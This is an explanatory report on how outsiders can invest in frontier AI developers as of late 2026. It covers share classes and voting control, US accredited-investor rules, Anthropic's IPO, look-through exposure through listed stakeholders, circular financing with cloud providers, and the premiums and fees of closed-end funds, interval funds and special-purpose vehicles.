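# Investing in frontier AI developers: public access to shares, and mission against financial returns in corporate governance

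## Who owns the frontier AI developers and how their shares reach the public

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The main American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. In China the best known are Zhipu, MiniMax, Moonshot and DeepSeek. Google and Meta have traded on the stock market for many years. The rest grew with money from venture funds, large technology firms and wealthy individuals, and retail investors (individuals investing their own money) had almost no direct way to buy their shares.

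Several frontier AI developers went public in 2026. Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January. xAI followed in June as part of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November after the largest share sale on record, which raised $81.3 billion according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI is still private and expects to list in 2027.

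### Money and votes

A share is a unit of ownership in a company. The beginners' guide *Stocks* explains that holders of common stock, the ordinary kind, can vote at shareholder meetings and receive dividends, which are earnings the company pays out. They can also sell their shares at a profit if the price has gone up, which is usually what buyers hope to do with shares in a fast-growing company.

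A share carries two kinds of rights. Financial rights cover dividends, the proceeds from selling the share, and a portion of whatever is left if the company winds up. In practice, control rights mostly mean voting for the board of directors, which can hire and fire the chief executive. A company can create several classes of share, each with different amounts of financial and control rights.

Google's parent company, Alphabet, has three classes of shares. Two of them trade on Nasdaq with the same claim on profits, but GOOGL shares carry one vote each and GOOG shares carry none. The founders hold most of the third class, which has ten votes a share and does not trade.

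Anthropic has taken the separation of votes from economic rights further. Under Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the public buys Class A shares, which carry one vote each and ordinary economic rights. Class N shares, held mainly by strategic business partners, have the same economic rights but no vote. Two other classes have votes but no economic rights. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally, and a trust holds Class T, which elects a majority of the directors. Anthropic is also a "controlled company", Nasdaq's term for a listed company in which one holder or group has more than half the votes for directors. This status exempts it from some of the exchange's rules.

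The same split appears in China in a somewhat different form. When DeepSeek first took outside money, in June 2026, its commercial investors got no votes and agreed not to sell for five years (a lock-up). A state-backed investment fund in the same round got votes and no lock-up, according to China Money Network's *The Rise of Moonshot AI and DeepSeek in China's AI IPO Rush* (2026). Describing who owns one of these companies therefore means saying both who receives the money and who can make decisions.

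### Private companies, and who may buy into them

A private company is one whose shares do not trade on an exchange. Its owners are typically the founders, the staff and investors who bought directly from the company. A public company's shares trade on an exchange, anyone with a brokerage account can buy them, and the company must publish its accounts regularly. ("Public" has nothing to do with government ownership here.)

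Under US law, a company must register any offering of shares with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, unless the offering qualifies for an exemption. A company that registers must publicly disclose detailed information, and in return it can sell to everybody. Private offerings do not require this disclosure, but the SEC largely restricts them to "accredited investors". American Action Forum's *The Accredited Investor Definition* explains this trade-off.

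A person can become an accredited investor in three ways, according to the SEC's *Private Placements under Regulation D*:

- an income above $200,000 in each of the last two years, or $300,000 together with a spouse or partner, and a reasonable expectation of the same this year
- a net worth above $1 million, alone or with a spouse or partner, leaving out the value of the main home
- certain professional licences, such as those of brokers

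The SEC reasons that accredited investors can look after themselves or absorb a loss, so they have less need of the protections that come with registration. Under the most common exemption, a company that does not advertise its offering may also include up to 35 investors who are not accredited, provided they know enough about finance to judge it. But it must then give those investors its financial statements and other information. If it sells only to accredited investors, it can choose what to disclose. A company that could raise billions from a few funds therefore has little reason to include investors who are not accredited.

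Private shares are also hard to resell. Buyers usually have to hold them for at least a year, may have signed a contract that restricts resale for longer, and then have to find someone willing to buy shares in a company that publishes very little information. The SEC's staff advise buyers to be ready to hold such shares indefinitely. Fraud law still applies in full, but the staff say that money lost to a fraudulent offering may be impossible to recover.

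Wealth is a crude measure of financial knowledge, and the SEC is considering other tests. In September 2026, it asked for public comment on letting people qualify as accredited investors by passing an exam or holding credentials such as an accountant's licence (SEC, 2026). The request itself did not change the rules. The INVEST Act of 2025, a bipartisan bill in Congress, also proposed reforming the definition.

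### How a company goes public

An initial public offering (IPO) is a company's first sale of shares to the general public, after which the shares trade on an exchange. The company starts by filing a registration statement with the SEC, normally on Form S-1. Most of the S-1 is the prospectus, which investors are supposed to read before they buy. It describes the business and its risks, the planned use of the money, and the rights of each class of share. It also includes audited accounts, which must cover three years for a company of Anthropic's size.

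SEC staff review the filing and often ask for changes. They check whether the disclosure meets the rules, not whether the shares are a good investment. The SEC's *Updated Investor Bulletin* notes that their clearance does not guarantee that the information is complete or accurate. Meanwhile, the underwriters, the investment banks that run the sale, ask their clients how many shares they want and at what price, then recommend an offering price to the company. The sale can go ahead once the SEC declares the registration "effective". The company must then publish a financial report every quarter (Form 10-Q) and a fuller one every year (Form 10-K).

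Anthropic filed a confidential draft in June 2026 and published its S-1 on 26 October. On that day, it had not yet set the number of shares or the price range, and nobody could legally buy shares in the offering (Anthropic, 2026). Trading began 24 days later, after Anthropic and some existing holders offered 980 million shares at $83 each, up to a fifth of them to retail investors (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*).

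An IPO can raise money for the company through the sale of new shares, and it can let founders, staff and early investors sell shares they already own. The proceeds from existing shares go to those holders, not the company. Anthropic's S-1 provided for both kinds of sale.

### Why the developers need outside money

The main reason is computing power, or "compute", which means the chips, data centres and electricity a developer needs to train models and run them for customers. Developers often reserve very large amounts of it years ahead. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, went through the S-1 and put Anthropic's compute commitments at about $800 billion. That was more than five times the $141.1 billion the company had raised from private investors since its founding.

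Anthropic still had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, and its operations brought in more cash than they used during the first half of the year. In early 2025 it spent about $2.51 on computing and infrastructure for each dollar of revenue, but by the second quarter of 2026 it spent 48 cents. The commitments are spread over years (the leases for Google's chips run for five), and future customers will presumably pay for a good part of them.

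Anthropic's revenue can fall short while its spending commitments stay fixed, and the company expects its growth to slow, possibly by a lot. Outside capital covers that risk and also pays for expansion beyond what the company has already ordered. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects Anthropic to need more compute than the $800 billion buys. Even the record IPO raised only about a tenth of that sum.

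Other developers are also raising money, including some that went public long ago. In June, Google announced plans to raise $80 billion for its AI build-out, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*. Cao (2026), in *Shares soar as Zhipu AI and Iluvatar CoreX launch secondary placements*, reported that Zhipu was seeking a further HK$31.4 billion (roughly US$4 billion) only half a year after its listing. DeepSeek reportedly took outside money partly to offer competitive stock options to researchers whom rivals were trying to hire away.

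Private investors were still putting very large sums into AI developers in 2026. Anthropic's financing brought in $110.8 billion in the first half of the year. But there are signs of a limit to how much these investors will provide at the prices the companies want. OpenAI set out in September to raise $30 billion privately at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. It has since lowered its targets to no more than $20 billion at $1.25 trillion because investors showed less interest than it had expected, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). One funding round is weak evidence, but it suggests why a developer might want access to the much larger pool of savers, pension funds and index funds that buy listed shares.

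### Who is for sale in December 2026

| Developer | Status | What an outsider can buy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google | Part of Alphabet, on Nasdaq since 2004 | Alphabet shares, with a vote (GOOGL) or without (GOOG) |
| Meta | On Nasdaq since 2012 | Meta shares |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, listed since June 2026 | SpaceX shares |
| Anthropic | On Nasdaq since 19 November 2026 | Class A shares (ANT) |
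| OpenAI | Private; expects an IPO in the first half of 2027 | Nothing on an exchange |
| Zhipu and MiniMax | Listed in Hong Kong since January 2026 | Shares of each company |
| Moonshot | Private as of September 2026; weighing Hong Kong and Shanghai | Nothing on an exchange |
| DeepSeek | Private as of July 2026; aiming for Shanghai in 2027 | Nothing on an exchange |

Someone who buys Alphabet or Meta shares mostly gets an advertising business, and a SpaceX share comes with rockets and satellites. Only Anthropic, Zhipu and MiniMax offer listed shares in a company whose main business is its AI models. ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) described Anthropic as the first major AI lab to become publicly traded, which is true only if "major" excludes Zhipu and MiniMax. Both had been trading long enough by July that early holders' lock-ups were expiring (Chan, 2026, *Zhipu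 AI, MiniMax shares to test Hong Kong market as lock-ups end*). Moonshot may also list. Ruberry (2026), in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot reportedly eyes Hong Kong, Shanghai dual-listing*, attributed its interest in two exchanges to its need for cash and a crowded queue of IPOs in Hong Kong.

OpenAI's target date for going public has moved several times. In August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that it would list in 2027, or sooner if growth held up (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). By mid-September the company had ruled out 2026, citing safety as its priority (The National, 2026, *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks*). In early November its president, Greg Brockman, said he expected it to be ready for an IPO in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). The latest target, as of 1 December,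 is the first half of 2027, and it could easily move again.

### Two problems for the outside investor

People inside a frontier AI developer know things that buyers of its shares do not, such as how the next model is performing, which large customers might leave, or what went wrong in a safety test. Economists call this information asymmetry. An S-1 reduces it but does not remove it. When Anthropic published its S-1 on 26 October, it left third-quarter revenue blank, although it had already shown some investors a figure of $16.8 billion. Mowshowitz thinks this was innocent, since 26 days is very little time to prepare figures to the standard of a prospectus. But anyone who relied on the S-1 alone knew less that day than the investors who had seen the figure.

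The other problem is that a developer's mission can conflict with the financial return that most people who buy shares expect. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. Its stated purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". A nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI. If a developer holds back a profitable model because it might be dangerous, shareholders bear some of the cost.

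Axios suggested that Anthropic's status as a PBC could lead some investors to pay less for its stock, because the company might put its mission ahead of their returns. Mowshowitz, who writes about AI risk, had nearly the opposite concern after reading the S-1. He thought that Anthropic, in trying to sound like a normal company, had played down both the danger of the technology and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

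## Exposure through listed companies that hold stakes in AI developers

Before Anthropic listed, most people could invest in it only by buying shares in a public company that owned part of it. Most people who want to invest in OpenAI still have to do this. A public company that investors buy for its stake in an unlisted AI developer is a listed proxy. Microsoft and the Japanese investment group SoftBank are the best-known proxies for OpenAI, and Amazon and Alphabet were proxies for Anthropic. All four have substantial other businesses, so a buyer needs to know how much of the share price the developer accounts for.

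### How to calculate the exposure

Look-through exposure is the part of an investment's value that comes from the AI developer itself. If a company worth M owns a fraction s of a developer worth V, its stake is worth sV, and the exposure is

sV / M

Suppose a company worth $2.5 trillion owns 15% of a developer worth $1.5 trillion. The stake is worth $225 billion, or 9% of the company's own value. If the developer doubled in value and nothing else changed, the company's shares should rise by about 9% before tax, or closer to 7% after US federal corporate tax at 21%. If the developer became worthless, the shares should fall by about 9%.

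This assumes that the stock market counts the stake at its full value. Investors may mark it down because the holder cannot sell quickly, or because they doubt V, which for a private developer is usually just the price in the last funding round. (Some funds that hold private shares have the opposite problem and trade well above the value of what they own.)

### The stakes in 2026

Microsoft put its stake in OpenAI at about 25% in its annual report for the year to 30 June 2026. At OpenAI's last valuation of $852 billion (Fortune, June 2026), that stake was worth $213 billion. Microsoft had 7.43 billion shares in January (*Form 10-Q*, 2026). *Microsoft beats Wall Street expectations with $90B in revenue* (Huamani, 2026) gives an after-hours share price of $426.03 on 29 July, which values Microsoft at about $3.16 trillion. The OpenAI stake was 6.7% of that value, and this percentage is Microsoft's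 look-through exposure to OpenAI. If OpenAI gets the $1.25 trillion valuation it is now seeking, the exposure rises to nearly 10% at the same Microsoft share price.

SoftBank is much smaller than Microsoft, so a stake of any given size matters far more to its shares. At the $852 billion valuation, each 1% of OpenAI is worth about $8.5 billion, which is 0.3% of Microsoft's market value but more than 4% of the value of a $200 billion company. SoftBank also borrows heavily to invest, which magnifies the effect of changes in OpenAI's value on SoftBank's shares, because SoftBank owes its lenders the same amount whatever OpenAI is worth.

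In June, Fortune (2026) could only estimate Amazon's stake in Anthropic, at a percentage in the mid-to-high teens, because Amazon did not disclose it. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives the exact stakes from the final IPO prospectus, 14.6% for Amazon and 13.4% for Google. The two holders' market values can be derived from *Amazon and Google Are Sitting on a $411 Billion Anthropic Windfall* (Ehsan, 2026), which compares the stakes with each company's value on 10 November.

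| Holder and developer | Stake | Value of stake | Holder's market value | Exposure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft in OpenAI | about 25% (30 June) | $213 billion | $3.16 trillion (29 July) | 6.7% |
| Amazon in Anthropic, shares only | 14.6% (19 November) | $161 billion | $2.92 trillion (10 November) | 5.5% |
| Amazon in Anthropic, with all notes converted | 23.6% (19 November) | $289 billion | $2.92 trillion (10 November) | 9.9% |
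| Alphabet in Anthropic | 13.4% (19 November) | $147 billion | $3.56 trillion (10 November) | 4.1% |

Someone who put $1,000 into Alphabet therefore got about $41 of Anthropic and $959 of other things.

Amazon has two rows because it also holds convertible notes, which are loans it can exchange for shares at fixed prices. Those prices are roughly $2.09 and $5.05 a share, compared with $83 in the IPO, so Amazon has a strong financial incentive to convert the notes eventually. A contractual cap of 12% on its share of Anthropic's capitalisation delays conversion. The higher of the two figures, 9.9%, is probably the better measure of what Amazon's shareholders stand to gain or lose.

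The percentage and the valuation must also be based on the same number of shares. Multiplying Amazon's 14.6% by Anthropic's widely quoted $1.5 trillion valuation gives $219 billion, which is over a third too high. Amazon's percentage is based on the roughly 13.3 billion shares Anthropic has issued. A $1.5 trillion valuation at $83 a share implies about 18 billion shares, presumably because that total includes staff stock awards and notes that have not yet become shares.

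### How dilution has changed the stakes

When a developer issues new shares to others, existing holders keep the same number of shares but own a smaller fraction of the company, which is called dilution. Microsoft said on 28 October 2025, in a statement that invest24 reproduces, that its stake in OpenAI was 32.5% without the recent funding rounds and about 27% with them. By June 2026 the stake had fallen to 25%, but its value had risen from $135 billion in October to $213 billion because new investors were paying much higher prices.

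Google limited the dilution of its stake in Anthropic by buying more shares. AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC agreed to buy $26 billion of non-voting stock alongside Anthropic's IPO, with Google and Nvidia taking $10 billion each, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). If another investor had bought Google's portion, Google would have ended up with about 12.5% of Anthropic instead of 13.4%. Its stake will fall to about 12% once Amazon converts its remaining notes, if nothing else changes.

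### Stakes and commercial ties

The look-through formula covers only the holder's stake, which is a share of the developer's value. It excludes revenue from commercial ties, which the holder earns by selling to the developer or reselling the developer's products.

Microsoft has both. It received $10 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the quarter to September 2026, about 11% of its total and more than it received from Xbox or from Windows and devices, according to Bishop's *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (2026). OpenAI plans to buy a further $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, according to 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026). Microsoft's profit from these sales will be much smaller than the revenue, because it has to build and power the data centres. But a Microsoft shareholder's exposure to OpenAI is clearly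 greater than the 6.7% in the table.

The value of Microsoft's stake in OpenAI and its cloud revenue can also diverge. If OpenAI prospered but rented its computers from another provider, the stake would gain value while Microsoft's cloud business lost a customer. If OpenAI lost ground to a rival that also rented from Azure, the stake would lose value, but cloud revenue might hold up.

Chipmakers' exposure to AI developers comes almost entirely from selling to them. Nvidia paid $10 billion for less than 1% of Anthropic, a stake that is tiny relative to Nvidia's own value, which is in the trillions. But Nvidia sells chips to most of the industry, so it gains from developers' spending whichever of them succeeds. This is also true of the big cloud companies, to a lesser extent.

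Buying shares in companies that sell computing power to AI developers is a bet on how much the developers spend, which may not match how well they do. Anthropic now spends far less on computing per dollar of revenue than it did in early 2025, but its revenue grew so fast that its suppliers still did well. With slower growth, the same gain in efficiency would benefit Anthropic's shareholders at its suppliers' expense.

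### Circular financing

Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity it pays for. Some of Amazon's investment will therefore return to Amazon as revenue, an arrangement known as circular financing.

If a cloud company invests $10 billion in a developer, and the developer spends it all on that company's computing, the cloud company gets its cash back, reports $10 billion of revenue and still owns the stake. The stake really costs it only what it spends to supply the computing. This isn't necessarily improper, and the developer gets the computing it wanted. But the $10 billion of revenue is weaker evidence of demand than ordinary sales would be, because the seller supplied the buyer's money.

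Anthropic has complicated financing contracts with Broadcom, Google and Amazon. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reviews the 33 exhibits filed with Anthropic's S-1. An Anthropic subsidiary leases chips from Broadcom, which will accept notes, a form of IOU, instead of cash for up to $42 billion of the rent. The notes normally carry 9% annual interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt instead of paying as it falls due. Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on Anthropic's revenue. Amazon has a credit facility for Anthropic that becomes available as Amazon delivers computing capacity, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (capefearadvisors).

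Some of the money Google and Amazon invest in Anthropic may return to them as Anthropic's spending. Google has invested about $33 billion, including the IPO purchase, and Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033. Based on the sums invested so far, at most about a quarter of Google's contracted revenue from Anthropic, and about a sixth of Amazon's, could be the investor's own money. The rest has to come from Anthropic's customers and other investors. That makes it hard to argue that all of the spending is circular, though the Broadcom notes come close to a circular arrangement for as long as they last.

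The stake and the cloud revenue depend on the same customer, which is the bigger problem for a shareholder. Amazon's cloud revenue rose 39% in the third quarter of 2026 and Google's rose 103%, partly because of Anthropic. Ehsan would value each stake together with the holder's cloud business, since the same dollars show up in both. If Anthropic failed, Amazon would lose the stake, a very large customer and the use of some expensive data centres, so its shares could fall by more than the 9.9% in the table. Outsiders cannot work out how much more because, as Rijo found, the price of the chips, the revenue targets tied to Google's funding and the capacity targets tied to Amazon's are redacted in the published contracts.

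Axios expected most institutional investors to "effectively index Big AI's circular economy", meaning they would own the suppliers, the investors and the developers together. Payments between these companies largely cancel out for such shareholders, but they still lose money if end customers spend less than the companies have planned for.

### How gains on a stake reach the holder's profit

A company can report a profit on a private stake without selling any of it. In the last quarter of 2025, for example, Microsoft reported net income of $38.5 billion, up 60% on a year earlier. Its investments in OpenAI accounted for $7.6 billion of that. Without them, net income was $30.9 billion, up 23%.

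Microsoft accounts for its stake in OpenAI using the equity method, which records changes in its claim on OpenAI's net assets (what OpenAI owns less what it owes) rather than changes in OpenAI's valuation. Losses at OpenAI therefore reduce Microsoft's profit. But when OpenAI raises money at a high price, Microsoft can record a "dilution gain", even though its percentage stake falls. According to bubbles.town, most of Microsoft's net gains from OpenAI in the nine months to March 2026 came from a dilution gain that followed OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025.

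Some made-up numbers show how this works. A company owns 30% of a developer with net assets of $10 billion, so its claim is $3 billion. New investors then put in $20 billion, which cuts the company's stake to 25%. But the developer now has net assets of $30 billion, and 25% of that is $7.5 billion. The company books a gain of $4.5 billion and has received no cash. (Microsoft's actual calculation is more complicated, because its rights in a liquidation differ from its percentage stake.)

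These gains are erratic. OpenAI cost Microsoft $3.1 billion of net income in the third quarter of 2025 and added only $0.2 billion in the same quarter of 2026, according to Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* results. Microsoft also publishes its profit without OpenAI, which is a better guide to how its own business is doing.

Amazon's gains have been much larger, at $62.9 billion on private investments in the first nine months of 2026, mostly on Anthropic. Anthropic, by contrast, reported a loss of about $80 billion for the first half of the year. Mowshowitz attributes the loss to Anthropic's own rising share price, because this made the convertible notes it owed more valuable. Now that Anthropic's shares trade daily, Amazon and Alphabet will value their stakes at the market price. A 10% move in Anthropic's shares changes the value of the shares Amazon already holds by about $16 billion, and Amazon's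 reported profit would rise or fall with it.

### Holders that compete with the developer

Alphabet's shares could fall even as Anthropic's rise, because Google's Gemini models compete with Anthropic's Claude for many of the same business customers. A 10% rise in Anthropic's shares adds about $15 billion to Alphabet's stake, or 0.4% of Alphabet's value. But if Anthropic's shares rose because businesses were dropping Gemini for Claude, investors might well take more than $15 billion off the value of Google's own AI business.

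So the formula can get even the direction wrong when the holder is also a rival. It works better for news that helps all AI developers, such as faster adoption by businesses. Google also recovers some of what it loses to Claude by reselling it through its cloud and keeping a fee. Amazon's own models, Nova, are probably a much smaller part of what its investors are paying for, which makes Amazon the cleaner proxy.

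### Holders without a vote

Amazon and Google hold Anthropic's non-voting Class N shares. The lack of a vote makes little difference to their shareholders' indirect exposure to Anthropic, because it does not affect the shares' economic rights. Class N shares also generally convert into voting shares when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, according to Anthropic's S-1. A buyer therefore has little reason to demand a discount.

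Amazon shareholders can vote at Amazon's meetings, but this gives them no influence over Anthropic because Amazon cannot vote at Anthropic's meetings.

Amazon and Google can also influence Anthropic because they supply much of its computing power and sell its products through their cloud marketplaces. Sales through those marketplaces and Microsoft's brought in about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its cloud providers may put their own computing needs first and may learn things about its business that help them compete with it. Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into these partnerships as chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said in November that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators.

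## Funds, special-purpose vehicles and tokens that hold private shares

A listed company such as Amazon or Microsoft gives its shareholders only a few per cent of exposure to an AI developer. Funds that mainly hold private shares, special-purpose vehicles (SPVs) and some blockchain tokens can give much more. An SPV is a company or partnership that holds one investment on behalf of many people. Buyers of any of these have a claim on whoever owns the shares, or on someone who has promised to pay out as if they owned them, but do not become shareholders in the developer.

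### Closed-end funds

A closed-end fund raises money by selling its own shares, invests the money, and lists the shares on a stock exchange. Anyone with a brokerage account can then buy them from another investor. The fund doesn't have to buy them back, so a shareholder who wants to sell has to find a buyer on the exchange.

The two best-known American examples are Destiny Tech100 (ticker DXYZ), which listed in March 2024, and the Fundrise Innovation Fund (VCX), which listed on 19 March 2026. Both hold Anthropic and OpenAI alongside other technology companies. British investment trusts work similarly. Anthropic made up 9% of Baillie Gifford US Growth Trust in September and 4% of Scottish Mortgage, according to Hedgeweek's *UK retail investors already own Anthropic, through investment trusts*.

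The buyer owns stock in the fund and can vote on the fund's affairs but not the developer's. American funds of this kind register with the SEC, so they have a board and must publish their accounts and holdings. Registered funds can still be risky. Fundrise calls its fund speculative and tells people to buy only if they can afford to lose everything. Costs can also be high. Destiny Tech100's annual expenses are 4.53% of its assets, according to CEF Connect's *Destiny Tech100 Inc*.

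### Why the price can leave the assets behind

Net asset value (NAV) is the value of a fund's holdings less its debts, per share. When an ordinary exchange-traded fund trades above NAV, a dealer can exchange a basket of the underlying shares for new fund shares and sell those at a profit, which pulls the price back down. Nobody can do this with a closed-end fund, so its price depends only on supply and demand for the existing shares. Short sellers, who borrow shares and sell them in the hope of buying them back for less, could bring the price down, but there may be few shares to borrow.

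Suppose a fund's NAV is $10 and its price is $25, a premium of 150%. The developer makes up 20% of NAV. An investor with $100 gets four shares, which have $40 of assets behind them, and $8 of that is the developer. In general, if the developer is a fraction w of NAV and the premium is p, the look-through exposure is

w / (1 + p)

which here is 0.2 / 2.5, or 8%.

If the developer doubles in value and nothing else changes, NAV rises to $12. If the premium then vanishes, the share price falls to $12 and the investor's $100 becomes $48, a 52% loss despite the developer's gain. For NAV to reach the $25 per share the investor paid, the developer would have to be worth 8.5 times its original value.

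Destiny Tech100's share price fell far below its peak even as its NAV rose. Ji reports in *The hot Fundrise VCX fund falls 45% as IPO mania subsides* that the shares traded as high as $105 soon after the fund's launch, when its NAV was less than $5. By the end of 2025, NAV had roughly quadrupled to $19.97, and Destiny Tech100 (2026) reported a rise of 210% in that year alone. In late March 2026, the shares traded at about $28, nearly three quarters below their peak.

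A high premium helps a fund's existing shareholders if the fund can sell new shares. Suppose a fund has a million shares, with the same NAV of $10 and the same price of $25. If it sells half a million new shares at $25, it will have $22.5 million of assets and 1.5 million shares, so existing shareholders' NAV per share rises by $5 to $15. The new buyers will have paid $25 for each share backed by $15 of assets. In September 2026 Fundrise announced a plan to sell up to $1 billion of new VCX shares, at no less than NAV plus the sales commission.

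### Premiums before and after Anthropic's listing

VCX opened at $31.25 and closed its first day at $76.16, when its net asset value was $18.97 per share (Chernova, 2026, *Public Venture Fund Sees Shares Surge in Opening Day*). Six days later it traded as high as $575. Someone who invested $100 at that price got about $3.30 of assets, of which roughly 55 cents was in Anthropic.

Small investors had few other ways to buy into Anthropic, and very few VCX shares were for sale. Most of Fundrise's more than 100,000 pre-listing investors could not sell for the first six months, according to The Star's *Fund with Anthropic stake extends drop in stunning IPO reversal* (2026). The price fell by about a third on each of the next two days, after Citron Research, a firm that bets against shares, criticised the fund.

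The lock-up does not fully explain the premium. Fundrise ended the lock-up early, in August, and about 17% of the fund changed hands in the first two days of trading, according to the newsletter CrowdfundedWealth. The premium rose from 68% to 116% despite the extra supply, so demand was strong enough to absorb the shares, at least for a few weeks.

The premium had disappeared by the time Anthropic listed. The November price below comes from Financial Samurai (2026), a blog whose author owns VCX shares and takes sponsorship from Fundrise.

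| VCX in 2026 | Price | Latest published NAV | Premium or discount |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 19 March, first close | $76.16 | $18.97 | +301% |
| 25 March, peak | $575 | $18.97 | +2,931% |
| 27 March | $173 | $18.97 | +812% |
| 12 August | $31.89 | $18.97 | +68% |
| 17 August | $41.00 | $18.97 | +116% |
| 20 November, the day after Anthropic listed | $14.30 | $21.70 | −34% |

Someone who bought at the peak and held until 20 November had lost 97.5%, although NAV had gone up.

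Destiny Tech100 seems to have followed the same path, from a premium of 47% in late March to a discount. The evidence for the discount is weak because it comes from a trader's post, reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Destiny Tech100 (DXYZ) trading at a 35% discount to NAV* (2026). According to the post, the discount was 35% on the morning of Anthropic's debut, and 40% of the fund was in cash. If both figures are right, and the cash is counted at full value, a buyer was getting the fund's other investments for about 58% less than their stated value.

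Bloomberg's *Funds Pitching SpaceX Rush to Lure Retail Investors Before IPO* (2026) pointed out in April that these funds would lose their exclusivity once the companies they held went public. Consistent with this, VCX fell 8.6% and Destiny Tech100 4.8% just before Anthropic began trading, according to EconoTimes' *Fundrise Innovation Fund Falls 8.6% Before Anthropic Trading* (2026). But closed-end funds normally trade at a discount, as Ji notes, and investors were also selling other technology shares that month. The frenzy had always centred on a few famous companies. *Robinhood’s Second Venture BDC Lists at a Discount* (2026) describes a fund of very young start-ups, also open to everyone, that opened 10% below its offer price in August.

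### What the stated NAV leaves out

The 34% discount is only as reliable as the NAV used to calculate it. VCX now values its holdings once a quarter and publishes the result about two months later. On 20 November the latest NAV was from 30 June and used Anthropic's $965 billion valuation from its May funding round. Financial Samurai estimates that NAV would be around $24.50 with Anthropic at its IPO valuation of about $1.5 trillion. The discount would then be about 42%. That estimate also dates quickly because Anthropic's share price has moved so much since the IPO. *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (Terrats, 2026) reports that the shares fell below their $83 offer price within a week and then rose as high as $123.20.

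Buyers also can't see everything the fund holds. At the end of March, VCX owned its Anthropic stake through three vehicles. By the end of June it had sold one of them, which held nearly a third of the stake, at around $258 a share. It valued the rest at $589 a share for the same date. If it had kept the whole stake, its NAV per share would have been $22.99 instead of $21.70. The filing gives no reason for the sale, and the vehicle may simply have reached the end of its life. In the same quarter VCX invested $64.3 million, about $54.3 million of it in vehicles whose legal names don't identify any company. Financial Samurai had to infer what some of them held from the price per share. The blog's author has every motive to speak well of the fund, which makes these complaints more credible than the same author's forecasts of its price.

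### Interval funds

An interval fund sells new shares continuously at net asset value (NAV) and, at set intervals, offers to buy some back at NAV. Its shares are not listed on an exchange. US rules require each offer to cover between 5% and 25% of the fund's shares. The ARK Venture Fund, which Cathie Wood's firm ARK Invest started in 2022, has a minimum investment of $500 and no wealth test. It has offered to buy back 5% of its shares each quarter.

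The buyer sends money through a broker or an app and receives shares in a registered fund, as with VCX, but buys at net asset value (NAV), so no premium can build up. Selling is harder. If the fund buys back 5% of its shares in a quarter and holders of 20% want to leave, each can sell only 25% of what they asked to. If everybody wanted to leave and the fund bought back 5% every quarter, about 81% of the shares would still be in the fund after a year.

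Trading at NAV also means trading at the fund manager's estimate, which can be wrong. Suppose a fund has 100 shares and a stated NAV of $10 a share, but its holdings are really worth $12 a share because a developer it has invested in has done well since its last funding round. A new investor buys 100 shares for $1,000. The fund now has $2,200 of assets and 200 shares, or $11 a share. The new investor has gained $100 and the existing holders have lost $100. When values are falling, the stated NAV is too high, and the investors who leave first are paid too much.

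In September 2026 Wood put an ARK fund with stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic on the Ethereum blockchain. Lange (2026) warned in *ARK Invest CEO Democratizes Access to OpenAI and Anthropic Through Blockchain Fund* that holders might still be unable to sell when they wanted to. A blockchain can record a transfer quickly, but it doesn't give a fund the cash to buy out its investors.

Interval funds are a type of semiliquid fund. Semiliquid funds held nearly $600 billion at the end of March 2026, more than twice as much as at the end of 2022, according to Morningstar (2026). Most of that money is unrelated to AI. Only 16% of the financial advisers Morningstar surveyed felt very familiar with such funds, even though they may be recommending them.

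### Special-purpose vehicles and their fees

An SPV usually starts when an organiser finds shares to buy, perhaps from a former employee of the developer or a fund that invested early. The organiser forms a limited liability company or a partnership, collects money from investors, and uses the new entity to buy the shares. The developer's register then lists the SPV as a single holder, though dozens of people may have invested through it. After the developer goes public or another company buys it, the SPV distributes the shares or cash to its investors and keeps its fees.

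An investor in an SPV owns an interest in the SPV. The value of that interest depends on the SPV's founding agreement, which sets what fees the organiser may charge, when it must pay investors, and whether it can be removed. Most SPVs sell only to accredited investors and publish no accounts.

Organisers who can't get shares themselves sometimes buy into another organiser's SPV. Each layer then charges its own fees. Suppose there are two layers, and each takes 5% of the money at entry and 20% of any gain over the sum it received. An investor puts in $10,000 and the developer's shares double:

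- The outer SPV keeps $500 and passes on $9,500. The inner one keeps $475 and buys $9,025 of shares.
- The shares double to $18,050. The inner SPV has made $8,550 more than it received, takes 20% of that ($1,710), and passes back $16,340.
- The outer SPV has made $6,340 more than it received, takes $1,268, and pays the investor about $15,070.

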